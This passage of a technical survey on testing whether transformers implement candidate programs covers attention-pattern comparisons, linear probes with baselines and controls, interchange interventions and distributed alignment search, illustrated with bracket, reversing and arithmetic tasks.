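For the complete string, `[[[[]]](((())))`, the averages come from 40 runs, and pairs of random patterns differed by 2.85. This baseline is of limited use because random patterns spread their weight and so resemble one another, whereas trained heads often concentrate theirs. On the unfinished strings, some networks attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the start, which is why the figures are so large.

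The variation depends heavily on the architecture. Fixing the first layer's output to type and depth cut it about tenfold. The networks with this minimal first layer are also a slightly unfair test of the stack-like program, because their second layer receives no positions. On "()([]", both "("s have the same type and depth, so the head must weight them equally and cannot single out the open one. The networks with a standard first layer don't have this limitation, and they varied more. In further experiments with two and three layers, first-layer patterns were nearly identical across runs (0.05 to 0.23), while second layers differed by 5 to 9 and third layers by about 24 to 26. Comparing only first-layer heads would therefore greatly overstate the agreement between runs.

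Wen and colleagues prove their claim about single weight matrices. They show that one can approximate any small transformer by pruning a much larger one with random weights, which means setting some of its weights to zero. For any one matrix in the large network, there are two ways to prune the network that leave that matrix identical but make the network compute different functions. So inspecting one matrix alone cannot, in principle, reveal which function the network computes. The result concerns specially pruned random networks and doesn't establish how often trained networks with different functions share a matrix.

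In their last experiment, Wen and colleagues added a training penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on a string and its predictions on the same string with nested, fully matched brackets in front. Adding these brackets shouldn't change the predictions. The penalty made attention more balanced and improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, around 16 times the training length. Under standard training, networks that violated the balance condition more did worse on long strings, but this correlation disappeared when Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on unfinished strings. Unlike Weiss and colleagues' attention supervision, the penalty doesn't specify which positions any head should attend to, so even a head that attends uniformly can satisfy it.

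### Attention as explanation

The same issue had already divided researchers who used attention weights to explain predictions about text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. One network that rated a film review as negative attended mainly to the word "waste", but moving the weight to "was" left its prediction at 0.01. Attention also correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one text at a time, separately from the parameters that compute them. This did not show that any trained network would attend this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks that copied the original's predictions with different attention, though the differences were less extreme. When they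 used the attention weights to guide a simpler network on film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 and the substitutes only 0.700. In their view, one pattern can be a valid explanation without being the only one. This defence is less help to someone who claims that a network runs a particular program than to someone who wants a plausible reason for a prediction, because the claim about the program is about what the network actually does.

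*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares training runs of the Pythia models. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but in different places in the network. Some patterns therefore recur reliably, even if the tester has to search for the head that has them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports nearly the same attention with different outputs, the reverse of Wen and colleagues' result. In models told not to use a certain word, the average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when they used it anyway and 0.012 when they complied. These are averages over all heads and layers, so differences between individual heads could have cancelled out.

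### Reading a mismatch and a match

If no head resembles a selector, the tester can reject the claim that a head implements that selector. The program may still give the right outputs, and the network may still compute the program's intermediate values. In Wen and colleagues' construction, the feed-forward block computes the type of the last open bracket, which is the value the stack-like program would copy. The network computes this value without the selector and one step later than the program would, so an alignment that looks for it only in the head's output could miss it.

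A looser comparison uses what the head moves instead of where it attends. The tester can compare the head's output with the result of the program's aggregate, or multiply each attention weight by the size of the value it reads. In the counting example, weighting by size removes the misplaced 0.8 and leaves only the start token. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists this correction and another that removes the part of the attention pattern that cannot affect the output. The tilted bracket head needs the second correction, because its two large contributions cancel only when added. Removing the part that has no effect takes out both of them and leaves weight only on the open "(", the position the selector picks.

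A matching attention pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. That pattern is unrelated to copying, though it looks like a meaningful rule. The network can copy by passing each token along the residual stream. Before relying on a match, a tester can train the same architecture with uniform attention, as Wiegreffe and Pinter recommend. If accuracy hardly drops, the task doesn't need the pattern. Training several networks from different starting weights also shows how much the pattern varies between runs.

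Blocking an attention pattern directly tests whether a particular trained network relies on it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports transformers whose closing brackets attend almost entirely to the last open bracket, and blocking that connection was "catastrophic". So the stack-like program can be right about some networks trained on brackets, even though Wen and colleagues' networks mostly did not use it.

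When a model has several heads, the result of removing one also depends on whether the others can adjust. Wen and colleagues compare two earlier studies of language models. In one, researchers disabled one head at a time and kept the rest fixed, and the most important heads were usually not the interpretable ones. In the other, researchers removed heads while continuing to train the network, and most of the remaining heads had recognizable functions. But after that much retraining, a remaining head may no longer do what it did in the original network.

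## Probing for a program's intermediate variables

An attention head can produce the value a program specifies even when its attention pattern is wrong, so a tester may prefer to look for the value directly. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a variable from the network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. The candidate program determines which variable to predict and, through the order of its operations, where in the network that variable should appear.

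### What to probe for, and where

For the reversing program, the most informative place to probe is position 0, where the output must be the last letter. Before the first head acts, the vector there depends only on the first letter and the index 0, so no probe can recover the length from it if the tester draws the letters at random. On "abcde", 1/`length` (0.2) should become readable after the first head, and `length` and `opp` (5 and 4) after the feed-forward layer. In the reversing network that Weiss and colleagues trained, the first head favoured the last position, so it may have passed on the last index, 4, instead of 0.2. A tester who probed only after the feed-forward layer could miss this difference, because `length` may be readable there either way.

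A probe's target has to be the exact quantity the program uses. The transformers in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) compute *b* raised to the power *a*^*x*, modulo a prime *P*. One of the simpler subtasks is to compute *a*^*x* modulo *P*, but the exponent that gives the right final answer is *a*^*x* modulo *P* − 1. With *P* = 7, *a* = 3, *x* = 4 and *b* = 2, *a*^*x* is 4 modulo *P* and 3 modulo *P* − 1, and only the exponent 3 gives the correct answer, 1. The value modulo *P* − 1 was easier to decode from models that had seen the subtasks first than from models that had not.

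Probing for raw inputs as well as intermediate values helps show where the network combines them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that does its intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. On a two-step problem, the result of the first step was readable throughout the hidden reasoning. The last input, which the second step needs, was mostly unreadable there but readable at the marker that ends the reasoning and at the answer. This fits a program that combines the two values at the end.

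### Fitting and scoring a probe

Let `h` be the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer and position. For a variable with a fixed set of categories, such as a letter, a linear probe computes `softmax(Ah + b)`, where the matrix `A` has one row per category, and is scored by accuracy. For a number, the probe is a linear regression, `ŷ = w·h + b`, and is usually scored by `R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²`, where `y` is the true value and `ȳ` is the average of the true values. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On new data, R² can be negative.

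If every test string has five letters, the variable `length` is always 5, so a probe that always outputs 5 is perfectly accurate, but R² is undefined because its denominator is zero. For this reason, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean squared error alongside R².

The tester should split the data by whole strings, fitting the probe on some and scoring it on others. A random split by position would put positions from the same string, which all share one length, in both sets. An early version of the probes in *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) had this problem. The paper's transformers read the shuffled edges of a 16-node cycle, then follow a given number of hops from a starting node, so every node on the way is a known intermediate value. Each prompt held five queries about one cycle, and the early split could place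 queries from the same prompt in both sets. The later split used 4,000 prompts for fitting and 1,000 different ones for scoring.

### Controls

A variable may be predictable from a position's token and index alone, before the network does any computation. For example, the RASP sorting program counts, for each token, how many tokens are smaller. In a string of *n* random tokens from a large alphabet, a token's rank in the alphabet predicts this count with an R² of about (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 0.96 for 50 tokens. A probe could reach that score on the input encoding, before the network compares any tokens. The tester should therefore report how well the token and index alone predict the variable as a baseline.

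In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) used a baseline of this kind with transformers they trained to find a given digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The formula for digit *D* is `⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B`, so they probed for `B^D`, the quotient, its rounded-down value and the answer. At the best layer and position, the probes scored 1.00, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.94. A regression on the raw numbers *N*, *B* and *D* scored only 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.33, which seems to show that the network had computed the quantities.

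An untrained network of the same shape is a tougher baseline, because it shows what a probe can decode before any training. Darade and Thorat found the intermediate quantities substantially decodable in such a network, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score for `B^D` at the earliest layer, but never more than about 33% for the quotients. In Sesodia and colleagues' task, by contrast, probes on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance, probably because following a chain of edges takes a series of exact lookups that random weights don't perform.

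Random labels test the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in a vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. The activations have no reason to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them has memorized a label for each word. They call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity. On labelling parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model, the results were:

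| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Random-label accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy and became much better at memorizing. For the reversing program, a similar control would assign each index a random number that stays the same across strings. If all the strings have the same length, `opp` also assigns each index a fixed number, so a probe could learn both tasks the same way.

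Sesodia and colleagues trained control probes on labels shuffled across examples. These probes never exceeded 19% accuracy, against a chance level of 6%. This control guards against a probe that fits noise, but not against one that memorizes a value for each input token, because shuffling also destroys the consistent pairing of tokens with values.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that word-level controls always give "love" the same label, even though it can be a noun or a verb, so the best model for such a control is a pure memorizer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore better used as a warning than to rank probes.

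Testing on held-out lengths rules out a probe that has learned a separate answer for each length. The tester could fit a probe for `opp` on strings of 1 to 60 and 71 to 100 letters, then score it on strings of 61 to 70. The probe's training data would include every value it must predict, but no strings of these lengths. The held-out lengths should lie within the network's training range, because the network itself may fail beyond it.

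The last control is to probe for the variables of a rival program. A high score for the candidate's variables means less if the rival's score just as high. Sesodia and colleagues' cycle allows a clean test, because 12 hops forwards lead to the same node as 4 hops backwards. In the looped network they checked, all the forward nodes became readable in turn, which is evidence for the 12-hop route.

Probes can often decode a competing program's variables too. Dai and colleagues probed a pretrained language model as it predicted sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces visible symbols. The value of a bigram predictor, which uses only the latest symbol, was highly decodable even where good prediction required a longer history. But replacing that value in those cases had essentially no effect on the model's output.

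### Reading length from position

A high final score can mean little, because a probe may be able to predict the variable from the position index alone. At the last position of a string, the index is *n* − 1, so a probe gets `length` from the input encoding. At other positions, the index only sets a minimum for `length`. If lengths from 1 to some maximum are equally common and the probe covers all positions, the index alone gives an R² of 0.25 for `length`. The index can predict `opp` much better, with an R² of 0.93 on strings of 31 to 40 letters, the narrow range used in Zavoral and colleagues' reversing experiments.

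Position 0 avoids this problem only until the first attention layer. A network with small random weights attends almost evenly, so its first head outputs roughly an average of the position encodings in the string. The average index of *n* positions is (*n* − 1)/2, so a linear probe can recover *n* from it. The signal is strongest on short strings, where one more letter changes the average encoding most. A probe may therefore be able to read the length after layer 1 even if training has not taught the network to compute it.

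The tester should therefore plot the score at each layer for both the trained and the untrained network. The layer where the trained network's score first exceeds the untrained network's is evidence about the program's order of operations. For example, if a four-layer network has its `flip` head in layer 2, but the score for `length` at position 0 rises above the baseline only in layer 3, then `length` is available too late to direct that head, even if its final score is high.

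Sesodia and colleagues found two networks that clearly differ in this way. One was a looped transformer that applies a block of four layers eight times, and the other had 32 separate layers. Both learned to follow the cycle. For four hops, the intermediate nodes in the looped network became readable one after another, a few layers apart, and the answer was readable by layer 16. In the network with separate layers, nothing beyond the starting node was readable for the first 25 layers, and then all three intermediate nodes and the answer appeared between layers 26 and 30. Only the looped network seems to take the hops at a steady pace.

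The layer at which a variable appears also depends on the probe. Dai and colleagues projected each activation vector onto the *k* directions of greatest variance before fitting a regression. With *k* = 9, the probabilities of the hidden states were readable mainly in layers 0–3 and 20–26 of a 28-layer model, but with *k* = 243 they were readable almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than probes on its second, but lower selectivity, perhaps because word identity was easier to read from the first layer. Comparisons between layers need the same probe and the same controls at every layer.

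### How the network might store a variable

A RASP program says that a position has `length` 5 but not how the network writes down the 5. The choice affects which probe works:

| Storage of the length *n* | Linear regression | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| the number *n* in one direction | exact | exact in principle |
| 1/*n* in one direction | R² of 0.23 on lengths 1–100, 0.96 on lengths 10–20 | exact in principle |
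| one-hot: a separate direction for each length | exact on lengths used in fitting | exact on lengths used in fitting |
| an angle on a circle | R² of about 0.61 | exact in principle |

The classifier can read a plain number by giving category *k* the score 2*kn* − *k*², which is highest when *k* equals *n*. With a hundred categories this takes finely tuned weights, which a short training run may not find. Encoding the number on a circle is also a realistic possibility. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition through a Fourier transform, which represents numbers by waves. If the number is stored one-hot, with a separate direction for each value, a regression cannot learn the right weight for a direction it never saw in use. A failure on the held-out-length test may therefore reflect the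 encoding rather than the absence of the variable.

A linear probe can also recover a variable that the network holds only as a combination of others. `opp` is `length − indices − 1`, so if the residual stream holds `length` and the index as numbers, the probe can do the subtraction itself. The network may never store `opp` separately, since the second head's query is also a linear function of the residual vector and can subtract in the same way. Similarly, a probe could recover `length` from a network that stores `opp` and the index but not `length`.

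In the bracket program of Weiss and colleagues, the variable `opener_matches` is true at a closing bracket if the opening bracket has the same type. If there are two types, round and curly, and the network stores the opening and closing brackets' types in separate directions, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right. A linear probe would therefore fail until a feed-forward layer had compared the types, so a rise in its score would suggest that the network computes the variable. A probe with a hidden layer could make the comparison itself, so its success would be weaker evidence.

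### What each result supports

A positive result that survives the controls means that the information is present at the probed layer and position in a form that a linear map can recover. This counts against programs that would not have it there yet. But it does not show that later layers use the information. In Darade and Thorat's interventions, for example, the output positions did not take the quotient from the place where it was most readable. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and that in high-dimensional activations they may also pick up spurious correlations. They recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, and testing each probe on data that differs from its training data in ways relevant to the task.

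A failed linear probe shows only that the variable can't be read linearly at the places tested. One of Sesodia and colleagues' looped networks reached the right answer after eight hops, although hops 2 to 7 never became readable. It may have stored the nodes nonlinearly, kept them at other positions or computed the answer another way. Before rejecting the program, the tester can probe for other forms of the variable, such as 1/`length`, and check that the same kind of probe recovers a known variable from the same vectors.

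Larger probes are poor evidence for a program but are more useful as evidence against it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures how much information the activations carry about a variable. If a large probe with ample training data cannot recover `length` at position 0 before the layer that contains the `flip` head, the information is probably missing and the program is wrong about that step.

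## Interchange interventions on a program's variables

A probe can find a program variable such as `opp` in a network's activations even if no later layer uses it. To learn whether the network uses a value, the tester has to change it and check the output. A candidate program makes this a demanding test because it specifies exactly which output should follow each change.

The usual way to make the change is an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. The tester runs the network on one input, the base, but sets one internal value to what it was on another input, the source. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The candidate program computes `x + y` first and then adds `z`. With base (1,2,3), the program returns 6. With source (4,5,6), the intermediate sum is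 9, and putting this 9 into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input. If the network holds `x + y` at some location, copying the activations there from the source run into the base run should make the network answer 12 too. An aligned intervention makes the same swap on a program variable and on the part of the network assigned to it.

A single swap is weak evidence for the program. The pair above cannot rule out a network that adds `y` and `z` first, because that network would also output 12 (1 + 11). Using (4,5,7) as the source distinguishes the two, because the program then predicts 12 and the other network would output 13.

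### Interchange intervention accuracy

The tester therefore makes many swaps and counts how often program and network agree:

`IIA = (1/|D|) Σ_(b,s)∈D 1[ P(b; V ← V(s)) = N(b; L ← L(s)) ]`

`D` is a set of input pairs, each with a base `b` and a source `s`. `P` is the program, `V` is one of its variables, `N` is the network, and `L` is the place in the network aligned with `V`. `V(s)` and `L(s)` are the values that `V` and `L` take on the source. The bracket equals 1 if the program's and network's outputs match and 0 if they differ, with the network's most probable answer taken as its output. If the base and source are the same input in every pair, the swaps change nothing and IIA is the fraction of inputs on which the program and network give the same output.

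In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), Geiger, Wu and colleagues define IIA over all ordered pairs of inputs, but they usually have to sample the pairs. The roughly 11.9 million five-letter strings, for example, form about 141 trillion ordered pairs. An IIA of 90% on 1,000 independently sampled pairs has a margin of error of about two percentage points. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), Asiaee works on "anytime-valid" evaluation, whose guarantees hold no matter when the tester stops sampling.

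### When a program is a causal abstraction

A program is a causal abstraction of a network under a given alignment when every aligned intervention has the same effect on both. For a program with one intermediate variable, this means an IIA of 1 over all pairs of inputs. If there are several variables, the tester must also swap them together, taking each variable's value from its own source input.

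The number of possible swaps grows quickly with the number of source inputs. In the hierarchical equality task, the network receives four objects and must determine whether `(w = x) = (y = z)`, meaning the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. The obvious program has an intermediate variable for each pair. With three possible objects, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources.

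*Causal Abstraction*, the 2025 theory paper by Geiger and others, defines the relation more exactly. An alignment sorts the network's activations into groups, one per program variable plus a leftover group that the program ignores, and translates the activations in each variable's group into a value of that variable. The program is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the program. Equivalently, the network can be simplified into the program by dropping the leftover group, merging each other group into one variable, and treating all activations with the same translation as one value.

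The translation from activations to variable values comes from running real inputs. The activations at `L` on "xyz" stand for `opp` = 2 because the program's `opp` is 2 on that string. If a string where `opp` is 3 produced the same activations, there would be no consistent translation and the program would fail the check. Interchange interventions cover only activations that some input produces, so they don't show what the network would do with an arbitrary vector at `L`.

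Trained networks rarely fit a program perfectly, and the theory allows for degrees of fit. The tester chooses how to compare outcomes, a distribution over interventions, and how to summarize the comparisons. IIA scores each output as a match or a mismatch and averages the scores. Other researchers have used the largest discrepancy instead of the average, which suits cases where a single failure matters.

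### Swapping `opp` in the reversing program

If the base input is "abcde" and the source input is "xyz", the source has length 3 and its `opp` is [2,1,0]. Setting `opp` at position 0 of the base to the source's value, 2, makes position 0 read from position 2. The first output must then change from "e" to "c", so the whole output changes from "edcba" to "cdcba".

The source's letters should not appear in the output, because `opp` is an address. If the first output became "z", the swapped location would already hold the final answer. If it stayed "e", either later layers would not use this location or another copy of the value would make up for the change.

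An output of "c" doesn't show whether the place holds `opp` or `length`, since a length of 3 at position 0 also leads to position 2. The tester can distinguish them by copying from position 1 of "xyz" into position 0 of "abcde". At position 1 of the source, `opp` is 1 and `length` is 3, so the output is "b" if the place holds `opp` and "c" if it holds `length`.

The result depends on how much of the vector the tester copies. After the first feed-forward layer, the residual vector at position 0 holds both the letter and `opp`, so copying the whole vector from "xyz" would also copy the "x". Position 4 copies the last output from position 0, so the full output would become "cdcbx" even in a network that ran the program exactly. The tester can either align the whole vector with both variables, in which case the program also predicts "cdcbx", or swap only the directions that hold `opp`.

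The choice of base and source pairs matters as much. If both strings have the same length, `opp` at position 0 is the same in both and the swap does nothing. If the test used only five-letter strings, the shortcut `opp = 4 - indices` would get a perfect IIA for the full program. Sources longer than the base also need care, because `opp` at position 0 is then an index that doesn't exist in the base, and the program's prediction depends on its default value.

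### Telling two ways of finding the length apart

The first head in the reversing network of Weiss and colleagues may find the length by reading the last position's index. Written as a program, that is:

```
last = aggregate(select_last, indices)
opp  = last - indices
```

Here `select_last` selects only the final position. This program computes the same `opp` as the original, so swapping `opp` gives "c" in both. Swapping the first head's output at position 0 doesn't distinguish them either. It replaces 0.2 with 1/3 in the averaging program and 4 with 2 in the other, and both changes give "c".

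To distinguish the two programs, the tester has to swap values before the head combines its inputs. Suppose the tester replaces the value that the first-layer head reads at the last position of "abcde" with the value it reads at the last position of "xyz". In the averaging program, this value is the indicator for position 0, which is 0 at the end of both strings, so the average stays at 0.2, the length stays at 5, and the first output stays "e". In the other program, the value is the index, which changes from 4 to 2, so the first output becomes "c".

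Only the first head should receive the new value. The index at position 4 is also a key for `flip`, so overwriting it in the residual stream would disturb the second head too. The 2025 theory paper by Geiger and others treats path patching, which swaps values along a single route, as nested interchange interventions.

An unchanged "e" is weak support for the averaging program, because a swap in the wrong place would also leave the output unchanged. A second swap should change the output under the averaging program but not under the other. With "abcdef" as the base, the tester replaces the value the head reads at position 1 with the value it reads at position 0 of "xyz". Under averaging, two of the six positions now have the value 1, so the average is 1/3, the computed length is 3, and the first output changes from "f" to "c". Under the other program, position 1 has no weight, so the first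 output stays "f".

| Base | Swap, with source "xyz" | First output, averaging | First output, last index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "abcde" | `opp` at position 0 | c | c |
| "abcde" | value the first head reads at position 4, from position 2 | e | c |
| "abcdef" | value the first head reads at position 1, from position 0 | c | f |

These entries are predictions worked out by hand from the two programs, not experimental results from a trained network. A real head that puts most but not all of its weight on the last position could produce a result between the two predictions. The tester should therefore record how far the output probabilities move as well as which letter is most probable.

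### Right on every input, wrong under swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a tiny example of a network that has perfect accuracy and still fails. The task is Boolean conjunction, where the answer is true only if both inputs `p` and `q` are true. The program copies `p` into one variable and `q` into another, then combines them. The network, with true written as 1 and false as 0, has two hidden units:

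`h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q` and `h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q`, with the answer true if `h1 + h2 > 1`.

When both inputs are true the sum is 1.05, and otherwise it is at most 0.55, so the network is right on all four inputs. The alignment assigns `p` to `h1` and `q` to `h2`. If we swap `p` from the source (true, false) into the base (false, true), the program has true for both variables and returns true. The network adds `h1` = 0.45 from the source to `h2` = 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95 and returns false.

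Each hidden unit carries a small contribution from the other input, and the network needs both contributions to cross the threshold. There are 32 swaps, one for each of the two variables in each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The network's output differs from the program's on six of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

The individual swaps are more informative than the average. The program returns true after eight of the 32 swaps, and the network matches it on only two of these. In both, the base and source are (true, true), so the swap changes nothing. The other 24 matches are on swaps where the program returns false, and a network that always output false would match those too. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the program is not a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment, although a single training step on one failed swap raised IIA to 100%.

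### Swapping queries, keys and attention patterns

A selector describes a relation between positions, so testing it requires swapping the queries, the keys or the attention pattern inside an attention head.

For `flip`, the queries hold `opp` and the keys hold the index. Copying the query at position 0 from "xyz" into "abcde" should move that row's attention from column 4 to column 2 and change the first output from "e" to "c". The query swap affects a single head, unlike a swap of `opp` in the residual stream. If the residual swap changes the output to "c" but the query swap leaves it as "e", some other component is using `opp`.

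Copying the key at position 1 from "xyz" into position 1 of "abcde" should change nothing, because the index is 1 in both. If the output changes, the head is comparing something besides indices, perhaps letters. The tester can also make a swap that should change the output, by exchanging the keys at positions 1 and 4 of "abcde" and leaving the values where they are. Position 0 attends to the key with index 4, which is now at position 1, so it copies "b". Position 3 attends to the key with index 1, which is now at position 4, so it copies "e". The output should be "bdcea".

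It is simplest to swap the whole pattern between strings of equal length, because the matrices then have the same shape. For reversing, the pattern depends only on the length, so swapping in the pattern from "vwxyz" should leave the output "edcba" unchanged. Counting is a more informative test because its selector depends on the letters. The counts for the three letters are 2, 2 and 1 on "§aab", and 1, 2 and 2 on "§abb". The values the head averages are the same in both strings, so running "§aab" with the pattern from "§abb" should give 1, 2 and 2.

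Swapping a head's attention pattern from the source run into the base run tests where the head reads from, because the base's values stay in place. Swapping the values while holding the pattern fixed tests what the head copies, and swapping the head's output tests both together. In the program, a pattern swap corresponds to an aggregate that uses the source's selector and the base's s-op.

This kind of test also applies to Wen and colleagues' bracket networks. If the stack-like program is right, replacing a head's attention pattern with the one from another string of the same length should often direct the head to a different bracket and change the answer. A head with uniform attention has the same pattern on every string of that length, so the swap has no effect. The program's selector then fails to match the network's behaviour as well as its attention heatmap.

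### Distributed alignment search

All these tests need to know which part of the activations to swap. Swapping individual neurons assumes that each variable has its own neurons, but a network can spread a variable across many. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with another network for conjunction. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

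`h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q` and `h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q`, with the answer true if `h1 + h2 > 1.8`.

With base (false, true) and source (true, true), swapping `p` should give true. Copying `h1` from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network returns false. This alignment fails because it uses the wrong axes. If the tester first rotates each hidden vector back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly `p` and `q`. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, and the network returns true. With this rotation, every swap matches the program, and IIA is 100%.

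Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. It has five steps:

1. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream at position 0 after layer 1, and a number of dimensions *k* for the variable.
2. Run the base and the source, and rotate both activation vectors with the same matrix.
3. Replace *k* coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish the base run.
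4. Compare the network's answer with the program's answer to the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The weights of the network do not change.
5. Freeze the rotation and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

If the *k* columns of a matrix `Q` are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen directions, the second and third steps amount to `h' = h_b + Q Qᵀ (h_s − h_b)`. The new vector `h'` matches the source vector `h_s` along those directions and the base vector `h_b` everywhere else. For `opp` in the reversing network, the training target for base "abcde" and source "xyz" would be "cdcba". The program supplies this target, so DAS needs no labels for what the activations mean.

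In their main experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer feed-forward network on hierarchical equality and tested three programs. One computes both equalities as intermediate values, another computes only `w = x`, and the third simply carries the identity of the first object forward. All three solve the task. The table gives IIA for the network with 16 neurons per layer, with the largest intervention size they tried:

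| Variables in the program | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Chance is about 0.50. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60 for both equalities in layer 1, so it did not find the structure that the rotation revealed. The scores with the rotation are each the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to fit it. They show that a suitable rotation exists for those pairs, but not that it works for new ones. For the reversing program, the fifth step should include strings of lengths not used in the search.

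A swap can also succeed when the directions hold only a variable's inputs and the network computes the variable elsewhere. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word. DAS found a perfect alignment for a variable stating whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then trained a second rotation inside the directions it had found, to see whether these split into smaller parts. The directions split into the identities of the two words with an IIA of about 0.97, so they held the pair of words rather than the entailment relation. On hierarchical equality, trying to extract the first object from the left-equality directions in the same way gave an IIA of 0.51, so there the network had computed the relation itself. A tester could use this method to check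 whether the directions for `opp` split into separate parts for `length` and the index.

### Larger models and later work

Ordinary DAS requires the tester to guess *k*, the number of dimensions, for every variable. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns *k* during training. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the task of saying yes only if a price lies between two amounts. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The best IIA was 0.90 for a program that checks the lower bound as a separate step and 0.86 for one that checks both bounds separately. It was 0.70 for a program that uses the midpoint of the range and 0.72 for one that uses the range as a whole.

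A score of 0.90 can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model into a better state. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the score for the two-bound program from 0.83 to 0.53 at one of the best locations. Each aligned variable needed only 5–10% of the activation space.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether alignments carried over to new prompts, because a flexible enough search can fit effects that arise by chance. They fitted a rotation with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it at 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. It was 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction, and also 0.83 when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

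*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses DAS to study how Llama models reason about cyclic concepts, and concludes that they use ordinary base-10 addition. *PLOT* (2026) addresses the computation needed to fit a separate rotation at every candidate place. It compares the effects of interventions on the program's variables with those of interventions at many places in the network, and matches them jointly. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that distributed swaps first appeared without a definition of the abstraction they test, and supplies one. The 2025 theory paper by Geiger and others handles these swaps by rewriting the network in new coordinates, without losing information, and checking whether the program abstracts the rewritten network. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines causal abstraction that arises through spurious pathways.

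DAS can also find little evidence of a variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a model. In each test pair, the base and source had different carries into one column but the same carry out of it, so the swap was predicted to change exactly one digit of the answer. An intervention succeeded only if the model produced that exact new answer, so a swap with no effect scored zero. On held-out problems, the success rates for the two versions were 1.6% and 12.5%.

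A result like this rejects the carry variable only in the place and form that the search covered. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search does not prove that the structure is missing, because the network may encode the variable in a strongly nonlinear way that no rotation can isolate, and because the tester can only try programs that someone has thought of. A search that swaps one location at a time could also miss a variable spread over several positions or layers.

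## Experiments where probes and interventions disagree

A candidate program can pass the probing test and fail the intervention test on the same network. If a probe reads a variable accurately but changing that variable doesn't affect the output, there are at least three possible explanations. Later layers may not use the information, they may use it through directions other than those the probe found, or another copy in the network may compensate for the change. Only the first explanation counts against the program. In the other two cases, the tester has changed the wrong thing or too little of it. Four studies from 2026 ran both tests on the same networks in enough detail to at least partly separate these explanations.

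### A quotient that the output never reads

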